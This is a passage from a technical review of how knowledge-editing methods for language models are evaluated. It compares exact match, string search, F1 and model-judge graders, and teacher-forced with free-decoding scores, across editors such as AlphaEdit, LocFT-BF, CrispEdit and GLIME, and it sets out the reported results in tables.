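Once a model writes and ends its own answer, the evaluator has to decide whether that answer gives the new fact, whatever its length or wording. The simplest grader is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer equals the gold target and 0 otherwise, often ignoring case and punctuation. String search accepts any answer that contains the target. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) defines it through precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the target, and recall, the share of the target's words that are in the answer. If $A$ and $T$ are the sets of words in the answer and the target, the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

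$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap T|}{|A| + |T|}$$

Two model judges can disagree about an answer without either making a mistake, because their written instructions can differ. Yang and colleagues tell their judge to mark repeated answers as incorrect, while Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, tell theirs that repetition alone does not make a correct answer wrong.

The table shows how these graders score five possible answers to the question of whom Grete Stern married, with "Horacio Coppola" as the target. The last two columns give the verdicts that the two sets of instructions call for, though an actual judge might sometimes return a different one.

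| Answer | Exact match | String search | F1 | Judge that rejects repetition | Judge that allows repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her husband was Horacio Coppola | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | Correct | Correct |
| Horacio Coppola. He was born in Madrid | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | Correct | Correct |
| Horacio Coppola? No, she never married | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Horacio Coppola Horacio Coppola | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | Incorrect | Correct |
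| Francis Coppola | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Exact match marks both the correct sentence and the wrong name as wrong. String search marks the retracted answer as correct because the text still contains the target. F1 gives the retraction and the wrong name the same score. It gives the repeated name a perfect score because it compares sets of words, and a set contains each word only once.

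Both judges should accept the answer that says Coppola was born in Madrid, even though he was born in Buenos Aires, because they check only the fact being tested. Exact match also accepts this answer if the evaluator cuts it at the first full stop.

### Three scores for the same edited models

Gu and colleagues scored the same models in three ways after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their judge used Yang and colleagues' prompt. The reliability scores were:

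| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free answer, exact match | Free answer, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The first score is almost certainly a match ratio, although Gu and colleagues call it "exact match with teacher forcing" and give a formula that requires the whole answer to be right. If each of 1,000 edits scored either 0 or 1, the average would be a multiple of 0.1%. All the free-answer scores are multiples of 0.1%, but the unrounded teacher-forced scores include 45.74%, 96.16% and 89.88%. A strict teacher-forced score would also have equalled the exact-match score for free answers to the same prompt, if those answers were cut at the target's length.

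Partial credit probably does not explain the whole difference between the first two columns. AlphaEdit loses 3.84% of the credit under teacher forcing, while 22% of its free answers fail exact match. If both tests used the same prompt and the gold length, each failed edit would lose about 17% of its credit on average. The failed targets would then have to average nearly six tokens, with only one wrong token in most of them. Typical targets are shorter, and although longer targets fail more often, a change in the prompt or the stopping rule is a likelier cause of part of the drop.

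The judge and exact match disagree in both directions. For AlphaEdit, the judge accepted at least 64 answers that exact match rejected, presumably because they worded the right answer differently. For RLEdit, the judge rejected at least 136 answers that exact match accepted. A competent judge should never reject an answer identical to the target, so the two graders probably scored different text. Exact match may have checked only as many tokens as the target has, while the judge also scored the text that followed.

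Whether exact match gives a higher or lower score than the judge depends on more than the editor. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored higher by exact match (64.0%) than with the judge (53.7%), while UltraEdit scored lower by exact match (23.3%) than with the judge (31.3%).

The choice of grader also affects how effective editing seems. RLEdit raises Llama 3's score over the unedited model by 54 points under exact match and by 25 points under the model judge. Exact match misses many of the unedited model's correct answers because that model wasn't trained on the dataset's short format. Part of the 54-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in that format.

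Baser and colleagues found a similar effect in unedited models. They trained a short prefix to bring back facts that an edit had replaced, then added it to the prompts of models that had not been edited. Averaged over three models, the share of correct answers rose from 35.8% to 55.1% according to their judge, and from 21.1% to 50.9% under a strict rule that the text must begin with the reference answer. The training rewarded giving the right answer immediately after the prompt, so the gain under the strict rule also reflects changes in how the models begin their answers.

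### String search compared with human readers

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested whether the choice of metric changes which editor looks best. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and with two methods that put new facts in the prompt. One of these supplies every fact in the batch and the other retrieves the four most relevant. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with 2,048 examples from each of four datasets, in batches of 16, and searched the first 20 generated tokens for the target. These are the CounterFact results for GPT-J:

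| Editor | Match ratio | Right answer more probable than the alternative | String search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |
| All facts in the prompt | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5% | 80.0% | 50.5% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |

MEMIT ranks first when the test compares two probabilities and last when it uses match ratio. In Pohl and colleagues' string search results, LoRA scores slightly lower than MEMIT on both models, although they write that MEMIT performs worst on this test too. The scores seem to combine questions about the edits with questions whose answers should stay the same, which would explain the unedited model's 61.4%.

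On RippleEdits, the choice of metric affects whether editing appears to help. Unedited GPT-J has the lowest match ratio, 35.3%, but the highest string search score, 54.3%. The dataset includes questions that test whether a model has forgotten what it knew, and an unedited model gets all of these right by design.

The ranking of editors depends on batch size as well as on the metric. With small batches, the prompt-based methods beat MEMIT on the two datasets that test reasoning from edited facts. Above 64 edits, putting every edited fact in the prompt fails on zsRE and CounterFact because the facts no longer fit. MEMIT loses less performance as batches grow. LoRA's settings were tuned for batches of 16, so its results at other sizes partly reflect that choice.

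To check string search, Pohl and colleagues had people read the edited models' answers to 200 questions and judge whether the first answer in each text was correct. One prompt began "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with Rome as the target. The model wrote about his career in the Italian parliament and then mentioned that he was born in Rome. The text passed string search because it gave Rome as his birthplace, although the question was where he worked.

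Such accidental matches became more common once the generated text exceeded about 30 tokens. String search rarely missed correct answers as long as the model could write at least ten tokens. The best length therefore lets the model complete an answer while leaving little room for the target to appear by chance.

The readers' verdicts also served as a test of two model judges, using texts of 24 tokens from GPT-J:

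| Grader | Agreement with human readers, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B judge | 62.5% to 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B judge | 89.7% to 95.5% |
| String search | 88.2% to 91.7% |

The larger judge was slightly better than string search overall, and the smaller one was much worse. But the comparison is biased towards string search. Three-quarters of the questions were chosen because, for at least one editor, the target first appeared in the second half of a 64-token text. At 24 tokens, these matches had not yet occurred, so they could not count as errors.

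### Why Yang and colleagues chose a judge

Yang and colleagues chose a model judge because it can accept correct answers worded differently from the reference. They also cite the popularity of model judges and their agreement with human judgment, but they don't report having people check their own judge. WILD also allows exact match as a cheaper alternative.

They rejected BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal vectors to measure how similar two texts are. It tends to overrate answers that are similar in meaning but factually wrong. Francis Coppola and Horacio Coppola are both men with the same surname, so the vectors for their names may be close even though only Horacio married Grete Stern. The part of a short factual answer that makes it right or wrong can be a small part of what BERTScore compares.

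The results include a partial check of the judge. On the bare question, FT-M produced every target token correctly, and the judge accepted 100.0% of its answers cut at the gold length. The judge therefore reliably recognises answers identical to the target. Its rejection of nearly all of GRACE's answers when the instruction was included is less informative, because the test includes only questions that the unedited model had failed. If the same judge made that selection, it may have repeated its earlier verdicts.

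With answers cut at the gold length, the judge and exact match usually give similar results:

| Editor, question alone | Match ratio | Judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ROME | 96.7% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| GRACE | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| WISE | 76.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |

Short answers leave little room for other wordings, so the judge adds at most about five points for every editor except GRACE.

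GRACE's exact-match score does not fit the other two scores. Token errors alone could explain the mismatch only if the targets were implausibly long. Differences in spacing or punctuation cannot explain it either, because FT-M was tested on the same questions and targets, and all of its answers passed exact match. Any GRACE answer with the same tokens should have passed too.

The most likely explanation for GRACE's 90.0% is a misprint, since 99.0% would fit its match ratio and judge score well. The paper also contains what looks like another copying error. It gives two judge scores for ROME with the instruction at the gold length, 78.3% and 78.9%, and the lower one is identical to ROME's exact-match score. The same is true of MEMIT, at 70.4% and 70.7%. These differences are too small to affect the paper's conclusions, but GRACE's 90.0% is not good evidence about how exact match behaves.

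### The case against judges

Gu and colleagues object that model judges are expensive, sensitive to prompt wording, and biased when they have to read long outputs for short targets. They also point out that a judge assesses only the text of an answer and cannot show whether the edit has replaced the old knowledge. The same is true of exact match and string search. They propose a separate multiple-choice test to check whether the old knowledge has been replaced.

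The prompt matters most for repeated answers, as the first table shows. Yang and colleagues' prompt is also unclear in places. One example marks "Malia" as incorrect when the target is "Malia and Sasha", but the explanation that follows mentions only contradictions and repetition, so the judge has to infer that incomplete answers are wrong.

More detailed instructions can settle such cases, but they involve choices that a reader might dispute. Baser and colleagues' judge rejects explicit denials and answers that mention the target only by accident. Answers it labels "uncertain" do not count as correct. However, when the target is "midfielder", it accepts the statement that a player is "a striker, but he's also a midfielder". Baser and colleagues publish the full instructions, so others can see which answers count as correct, but they do not report checking the judge against human readers.

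Long outputs are easier to deal with. An evaluator can cut the answer off after the first sentence or set a lower token limit, although this hides any later contradiction from the judge. Or the judge can read the whole text and score factual accuracy and repetition separately.

A model judge adds little delay when requests are sent in parallel, although the evaluator still pays for each one. Gu and colleagues report 651 minutes for the judge, compared with 1.8 minutes for exact match on free answers and 0.05 minutes for teacher forcing. But they calculated the 651 minutes for requests sent one at a time. They actually sent 100 requests in parallel, which implies a running time of about six and a half minutes.

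Combining graders would lower the cost further, because an answer that matches the target in full doesn't need a judge. With AlphaEdit's exact-match score of 78.0%, only 220 of the 1,000 answers would need one. This works only if exact match checks everything the model wrote, because a check of just the first few tokens will accept answers that go on to contradict themselves.

### Checking judges against people

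In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) graded longer texts from edited models with a machine-rated survey and a classifier, and reported that their automatic ratings correlated well with human ones.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with a detailed rubric. The paper's questions require the edited model to combine an edited fact with one it learned before the edit. For example, after an edit that changes Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia, the model has to name a famous food from his home city. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, writes a short explanation for each answer and scores the answer from 0 to 5 for factuality and for fluency. It must choose the lower score in uncertain cases.

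The rubric deals with two of the problem cases in the first table. An answer that states the new fact but then retracts it and returns to the old one gets 0 for factuality. Repetition lowers the fluency score, so a model can get credit for the right fact even if it writes badly.

Ye and colleagues had people score 100 of the answers using the same rubric. The average factuality score was 3.21 from the judge and 3.17 from the human raters. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency. This is better evidence than a general claim that model judges agree with people, because it concerns edited models and the rubric the study used.

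However, a high correlation does not show how often the judge is wrong about individual answers. The scores tend to lie at the extremes. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of answers got 5 and 24.2% got 0. A judge can therefore achieve a high correlation by recognising the obvious successes and failures, even if it often gets the mixed answers wrong, where a judge is most useful. Ye and colleagues also do not report how well the human raters agreed with one another.

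For a success rate, the more useful figures are the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $s$, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $f$. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The larger judge in Pohl and colleagues' check was roughly 90% accurate. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a reported success rate of 38.5% corresponds to a true rate of 35.6%. Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 96.8% to 38.5%.

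They could still change the order of two editors with similar scores, such as RLEdit and UltraEdit, which Gu and colleagues' judge scores 2.3 points apart. The order would stay the same if $s$ and $f$ were the same for both editors. But editors fail in different ways, and a judge may be better at recognising a wrong name than a right name followed by a contradiction, so the human check would need a separate sample of answers from each editor.

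## Many edits in sequence and the editors tested since 2025

Anyone who maintains a deployed model will want to change more than one fact. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the older protocol with WILD again after 1,000 edits to the same model, made one at a time. They used QAEdit questions that all three of their unedited models had answered wrongly. These are the reliability scores after the last edit, with the older protocol's score first and WILD's second:

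| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3% → 53.1% | 96.0% → 45.4% | 92.5% → 22.9% |
| WISE | 80.2% → 19.5% | 73.5% → 6.0% | 52.6% → 7.2% |
| GRACE | 37.0% → 1.5% | 41.6% → 1.8% | 36.8% → 2.2% |
| ROME | 11.4% → 0.1% | 5.9% → 0.1% | 3.4% → 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% → 0.2% | 5.8% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | – |

Under WILD, only FT-M gets a substantial share of answers right on all three models. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for the other editors, but that figure includes FT-M, and without it the average is below 3%.

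### Damage that shows in both scores, and damage that does not

ROME and MEMIT fail both tests. Under the older protocol, ROME scored 98.7% after a single edit to Llama-3-8b but only 3.4% after 1,000 edits. An intact model that had learned none of the answers would score much higher through partial credit alone, so the 3.4% means that the edited model can no longer complete a name even when given the first half of it.

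Jung and colleagues give examples of such models' output after 1,000 edits. Asked about the citizenship of the film director Frank R. Strayer, a model edited with a revised version of ROME repeats the word "INTERRUPTION", and one edited with MEMIT writes "United United United". Damage of this kind is detectable without free decoding.

GRACE also loses most of its score under the older protocol, but for a different reason. It does not change the model's weights, and its locality is still 100% after 1,000 edits. Its score of 36.8% on Llama-3-8b is almost the same as the 36.6% it gets on reworded questions after a single edit, where the stored edit rarely takes effect. By the end of the sequence, most of the stored edits probably no longer take effect even on the original questions, and the remaining score is partial credit.

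FT-M shows the opposite pattern. On Llama-3-8b, the sequence lowers its score by 7.5 points under the older protocol and by 33 points under WILD. The gap between protocols is even wider on the other datasets. FT-M scores 87.9% under the older protocol and 1.3% under WILD on zsRE, and 78.2% and 8.0% on CounterFact. Most CounterFact targets are a single token, so leaked content and partial credit can explain little of the 70-point gap there. The model still ranks the right token first after the edit prompt in nearly four cases out of five, but almost all of these answers fail under WILD because of the added instruction or the text the model writes after the answer.

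FT-M's locality also falls, from 12.7% under the older protocol to 0.4% under WILD on QAEdit with Llama-3-8b. Nearly all of the edited model's free answers to unrelated questions have changed, so FT-M is unusable even though it is the best editor in this test.

WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat shows a similar gap after many edits, with 80.2% under the older protocol and 19.5% under WILD, but the gap was already there after a single edit, when the scores were 99.8% and 21.6%. Over the sequence, WISE's score fell about 20 points under teacher forcing and only two in free decoding, although the two tests used different sets of questions. A large gap after many edits therefore doesn't prove that the sequence caused it.

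### How earlier edits disappear

To see when the losses occur, Yang and colleagues split 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20. They used MEMIT to write the batches into Llama-3-8b one after another, and after each batch they tested the model separately on every batch written so far. Reliability on the first batch started high but fell sharply as later batches were added. Each new batch also had lower initial reliability than the one before.

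Larger batches help MEMIT because fewer later edits disturb the earlier ones. It did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in a single operation. FT-M did best when it edited one fact at a time, and it got worse as batches grew. No combination of editor and batch size reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 edits.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a second 2025 paper led by Wanli Yang and Fei Sun, reports a similar experiment with FT-M that shows forgetting alone. It divided 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct into five groups of 200, applied in sequence. After the last edit, the model answered 51% of the oldest group correctly, then 71%, 76%, 86% and 96% of the newest. FT-M could still write new facts almost perfectly, but each new one damaged those already in place. The overall average of 76% doesn't show that older edits were less likely to survive.

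### LocFT-BF and the order of training

That paper blames the order in which editing researchers run fine-tuning. Let $\ell_i(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ be the loss on edit $i$ for a model with weights $\theta$. A depth-first run lowers $\ell_1$ until the model has memorised the first answer, then does the same for $\ell_2$, and never returns to the first. A breadth-first run minimises the average over all $n$ edits,

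$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta),$$

by going through the whole set several times in small batches, as people normally do when they fine-tune a model. If one edit disturbs another, the next pass can repair it.

Yang and colleagues tested the change of order by itself, with 1,000 zsRE edits and a batch size of one for both orders. FT-M's reliability in free decoding rose from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100.0% on Mistral-7B. The edited models still did badly on general tasks such as arithmetic and translation, where Llama's average fell from 57.3% before editing to 39.3%. Larger batches recovered much of this loss, which suggests that updates based on a single fact were too erratic.

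They then searched for the best place to edit. In Llama-3-8B, they tried five parts of each of the 32 layers, 160 locations in all. Nearly every location gave almost perfect reliability, which is some evidence against the idea that facts are stored in a few particular layers. The locations differed in how well edits carried over to rewordings and how much general ability the model kept. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they chose one matrix in the feed-forward block of layer 22. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, is ordinary fine-tuning of that matrix in breadth-first order.

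These are their results for 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a general-ability score of 57.3% before editing:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| WISE | 4.2% | 3.5% | – |

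LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, beating the next best editor by an average of 34 points. Other editors were much less consistent across models. AlphaEdit, for example, scored below 4% on zsRE with both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

With 100,000 zsRE edits, LocFT-BF kept near-perfect reliability on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the only other methods in this test, lost general ability sharply beyond 20,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-72B, LocFT-BF reached 99.8% reliability after 100,000 edits, and general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. Generalization, measured on reworded questions, was 57.6%.

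Breadth-first training needs all the edits at once, so it is not sequential editing in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues reply that a user can add each new edit to the accumulated set and retrain, or wait for a small batch. They report 0.27 seconds per edit for 3,000 zsRE edits. At that rate, retraining from scratch on all the accumulated edits after each new one would take about 14 days of computing to reach 3,000. Retraining after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours in total.

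### CrispEdit and its rerun of earlier editors

The editor in *CrispEdit* also fine-tunes in small batches, but it restricts the directions in which the weights can move. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make the edits probable while keeping

$$(\theta-\theta_0)^{T}\, G\, (\theta-\theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The matrix $G$ describes how steeply the model's loss on general text rises in each direction. At every training step, the method removes the part of the gradient that points in steep directions and follows the rest. Since $G$ is far too large to store, the method approximates it layer by layer with pairs of smaller matrices computed from Wikipedia text. AlphaEdit's projection is a stricter version of the same idea. It forbids changes to a layer's output on the preserved inputs even where those changes would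 not affect the loss.

*CrispEdit* compares this method with eleven others, including its own sequential version, CrispEdit-Seq, which applies the edits in groups of 100. The table gives reliability after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adam-NSCL fine-tunes with a projection similar to AlphaEdit's.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | WILD with the instruction | WILD, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
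| None | 25.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| CrispEdit | 99.1% | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.1% | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.1% | 46.8% | 9.9% |
| Adam-NSCL | 98.8% | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 98.3% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| LoRA | 93.4% | 9.1% | 18.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7% | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| UltraEdit | 61.9% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The unedited model scores about 25% under teacher forcing and about 2% under free decoding, so nearly all of the edited models' free-decoding scores come from editing.

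CrispEdit and plain fine-tuning have the same teacher-forced score and differ mainly in the projection, which raises the free score from 46.8% to 80.5% with the instruction and from 9.9% to 57.4% without it. The researchers also varied the number of text samples used to compute the projection. With the instruction, the score was 53.6% for 10 samples, 74.2% for 100 and 78.4% for 500. The model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 48.8% to 72.3% over the same range.

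This is the clearest evidence so far of damage that teacher-forced scoring does not detect. Plain fine-tuning installs the facts but weakens the model's general ability to give a short answer and stop. In one example, the target is "endangered species", and the fine-tuned model repeats the phrase dozens of times.

The paper attributes the failures of MEMIT and MEND to the same cause, stating that such methods do well under teacher forcing. But in its own results, both score 0.0% on zsRE under teacher forcing. The edited models had collapsed, and no change to the test would have raised their scores.

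CrispEdit's lead over its rivals is less secure than it appears in the table. The researchers set its threshold for how many directions count as steep to a different value for zsRE than for the other two datasets. The chosen value gave the highest zsRE score of the seven they tried. With the value used for the other datasets, CrispEdit scores 71.2% on zsRE with the instruction, about the same as AlphaEdit and LocFT-BF, which ran with settings from the EasyEdit toolkit. When the prompt is the question alone, AlphaEdit beats CrispEdit on CounterFact (50.5% against 38.4%) and on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real facts from Wikipedia (73.9% against 28.4%).

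CrispEdit-Seq never returns to earlier groups of edits, yet it scores above 70% with either prompt. It protects earlier edits by adding them to the text whose loss the projection preserves. A single pass through the edits, as in depth-first training, can therefore work if something else prevents overwriting.

### GLIME's paired scores

GLIME, the editor that Jung and colleagues propose, is truly sequential. It makes one edit at a time and adds two terms to the usual loss:

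$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term is the editing loss on three randomly chosen earlier edits. The preference term trains the model to prefer the better of two replies to ordinary questions unrelated to the edits. GLIME also removes from each gradient the directions that earlier edits used. Without replay, reliability in free decoding falls from 83.0% to 65.7%, and without any of the three additions it falls to 15.8%.

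The paper gives both scores for every editor. These are the reliability scores after all edits, with teacher forcing first and free decoding second:

| Editor | MQuAKE, Llama 3.1 | MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 | zsRE, Llama 3.1 | zsRE, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 93.7% → 83.0% | 95.8% → 77.2% | 91.5% → 67.0% | 94.8% → 41.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2% → 60.4% | 98.6% → 20.1% | 88.2% → 53.8% | 98.4% → 35.4% |
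| WISE | 47.9% → 19.3% | 51.2% → 27.4% | 37.9% → 7.3% | 46.3% → 23.1% |
| GRACE | 31.0% → 3.5% | 34.9% → 5.0% | 37.8% → 2.1% | 41.4% → 2.4% |

On Llama 3.1 with MQuAKE, GLIME's lead over AlphaEdit grows from 2.5 points under teacher forcing to 22.6 in free decoding. On Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit beats GLIME on both datasets under teacher forcing but trails it on both in free decoding. AlphaEdit also scores below WISE in free decoding on MQuAKE, although its teacher-forced score is 47 points higher.

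This paper's free-decoding test accepts the target anywhere in the first 16 tokens, so a model isn't penalized for continuing past the answer. One printed reply from a model edited with WISE, "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada", passes this string search even though the paper lists it as a failure. GLIME's reliability on MQuAKE with Llama 3.1 is 77.5% when GPT-4o is the judge, about five points lower than with string search.

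AlphaEdit's losses must therefore have another cause. In the Strayer example, the model edited with AlphaEdit says it has no information on him. Instruction-tuned models learn to answer this way when asked about obscure people in their chat template. The edit used a bare sentence without the template, so it may not have changed this behavior. One example cannot show how common such refusals are.

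After 1,000 edits, both GLIME and AlphaEdit did better on recent edits than on old ones, but GLIME's success rate was higher throughout the sequence. In a longer run on zsRE, AlphaEdit deteriorated sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME stayed fairly stable up to 5,000.

### Why LocFT-BF scores 99% in one study and 70% in another

The LocFT-BF paper and *CrispEdit* both report free-decoding results for 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and both say that they follow WILD. They agree fairly well on AlphaEdit but not on the other editors:

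| Editor | 2025 study | 2026 study, with the instruction | 2026 study, question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 98.97% | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 70.1% | 48.1% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The appendices describe the settings in unequal detail:

| Setting | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Stop token in the edit target | Added for every editor | Not mentioned |
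| Test prompt | Exact wording not given | The instruction and question, or the question alone |
| End of the answer | Exact rule not given | Full stop, line break, end-of-text token or 40 tokens |
| Grader | Not specified | GPT-4o-mini |
| Settings of rival editors | Official settings, with tuned batch sizes | EasyEdit's settings |

The end-of-sequence token is the most likely reason for LocFT-BF's two scores. Yang and colleagues noted that editing code leaves out this token, which normal fine-tuning includes. They added it to every target, so each edit also taught the model to stop.

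The teacher-forced scores in *CrispEdit* suggest that its rerun did not do this. In that rerun, LocFT-BF gets 99.1% of target tokens right. If no target is longer than five tokens, at most 4.5% of the edits contain an error, so at least 95% of greedy answers to the same bare question begin with the complete target. The judge accepts only 25.2% of answers, so it must reject about 70% even though they begin with the complete target. This could hardly happen if the model had learned to stop after the target.

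The same calculation largely rules out poor training as the explanation. Different learning rates or layers might change how well an edit carries over to new prompts, but the model had clearly learned the facts. Yang and colleagues also ran LocFT-BF in a second software library, which averages the loss over tokens instead of over examples. Reliability on zsRE changed only from 99.0% to 95.1%, but generalization on CounterFact rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, so small implementation details can greatly affect results on reworded prompts.

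The prompt probably also explains part of the difference. In the 2025 study, LocFT-BF scored 99.7% on CounterFact's edit prompts and 33.2% on the "rewordings", which are the same prompts with irrelevant text in front. An editor this sensitive to added text would probably lose some points if the tester put an instruction before the edit question. Its near-perfect reliability suggests the test prompt had the same form as the training prompt, whether that was the bare question or a shared template.

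If so, the test behind the 99% is easier than it appears, because the model had trained on the same prompt, answer and stop token. The score shows that LocFT-BF can store thousands of complete answers in one model, which most earlier editors could not do. It is weak evidence of how the model responds when a user's prompt looks different. The generalization scores are a better guide to those responses.

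A comparison between the two 2025 papers led by Wanli Yang fits this account badly. Both tested FT-M in depth-first order on Mistral-7B with 1,000 zsRE edits and free decoding. FT-M scored 46.5% in the earlier paper, which used no stop token, and 41.1% in the later one, which did. On CounterFact, the score rose from 53.8% to 59.7%. If running on past the answer was the main problem, the stop token should have helped much more. Other settings may have changed between the papers, or overwriting may have cancelled the benefit.

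KLOD's results offer some support for the stop-token explanation. Jeong and colleagues trained KLOD in the same setup as LocFT-BF, with the same layer and breadth-first order, and both methods scored above 99% on CounterFact under free decoding. If that setup added the stop token to the targets, as LocFT-BF's original setup did, the token would explain these scores more simply than KLOD's limit on how far each edit goes. This is a guess, because the formulas for KLOD do not show a stop token.

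MEMIT's scores need a separate explanation because in the 2026 study it also fails under teacher forcing, so the model had collapsed before anyone tested its freely decoded answers. The likely reason is the batch size, since MEMIT benefits greatly from writing all its facts at once and only the 2025 study tuned this setting.

The two studies also disagree about scale. In *CrispEdit*, LocFT-BF falls from 69.5% to 53.5% when the number of edits rises to 10,000, and the paper concludes that a single layer lacks the capacity for so many facts. But the LocFT-BF paper stored ten times as many in a single layer of the same model. Limited capacity is therefore an unlikely cause, and growing damage to the model's other behavior would fit both results. Teacher-forced scores at 10,000 edits would help to decide between these explanations, but *CrispEdit* does not report them.

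The two papers do not provide enough evidence to determine how much of the 30-point difference comes from the stop token, the prompt or the grader. Four runs of LocFT-BF would separate the effects of the stop token and the prompt. The target would either include or omit the stop token, and each version would be tested on the bare question and on the question with the instruction.

### Level or ranking

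Moving from teacher forcing to free decoding changes the order among editors that still work, but roughly preserves it at the bottom of the table, where collapsed models fail both tests. In *CrispEdit*, ten of the twelve editors score above 30% on zsRE under teacher forcing, including one-at-a-time versions of fine-tuning and LoRA. These ten form 45 pairs, three of which are tied at 99.1%. Of the other 42, 11 change order in free decoding with the instruction, and 15 change order with the question alone.

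Some of these reversals are large. LoRA is seven points ahead of AlphaEdit under teacher forcing and 61 points behind it in free decoding with the instruction. The three editors that tie at 99.1% under teacher forcing range from 46.8% to 80.5% when the model answers freely. Teacher-forced scores can be used to identify an editor that has failed, but not to choose among those that pass.

Rankings from free decoding also differ between studies. LocFT-BF is 34 points ahead of AlphaEdit in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, it is level with AlphaEdit when the prompt includes the instruction and 23 points behind when it does not. Each new editor also scores higher than its rivals in the paper that introduces it, where its designers chose its settings more carefully than those of the rivals. A ranking from free answers therefore holds only for the prompt, number of edits and form of edit target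 used to produce it, and a missing stop token can reverse it.

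## What a correct free answer does and does not show

If an edited model answers "Horacio Coppola" when asked about Grete Stern's husband, and then stops, the edit has worked on that prompt. The person who made the edit may want more than that. The model might need to give the new answer whatever else is in the prompt, or to have lost the old answer altogether. Different tests bear on these claims:

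| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Match ratio | Very little, because of partial credit |
| Free answer to the edit question | The model gives the new answer to this question |
| Free answers to rewordings or longer prompts | It gives the new answer in the contexts tested |
| New answer more probable than the old one | The new answer beats the old one on this prompt, though the model may write neither |
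| Choice between the old and new answers | The new answer wins when the model sees both |
| Failed attempts to bring the old answer back | The old answer is gone, as far as these attempts can detect |

Some edits should leave the old answer recoverable. A model updated with the name of a new prime minister should still be able to name the previous one, whereas an edit that removes someone's private address has failed if the address can be recovered.

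### Choosing between the old answer and the new

Gu and colleagues gave edited models a multiple-choice question whose options were the unedited model's answer and the gold target. One version added "uncertain" as a third option. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the gold target in a free answer but does not choose it from the list.

After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time with AlphaEdit, 41.9% with RLEdit and 37.3% with UltraEdit, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model. RLEdit's free answers matched the target in 72.5% of cases, so at least 30.6% of its edits show surface compliance, meaning that the model gives the new answer freely but does not choose it. The minimum for UltraEdit is 21.2%. AlphaEdit's two scores are nearly equal, so its rate of surface compliance could be between zero and 20.6%.

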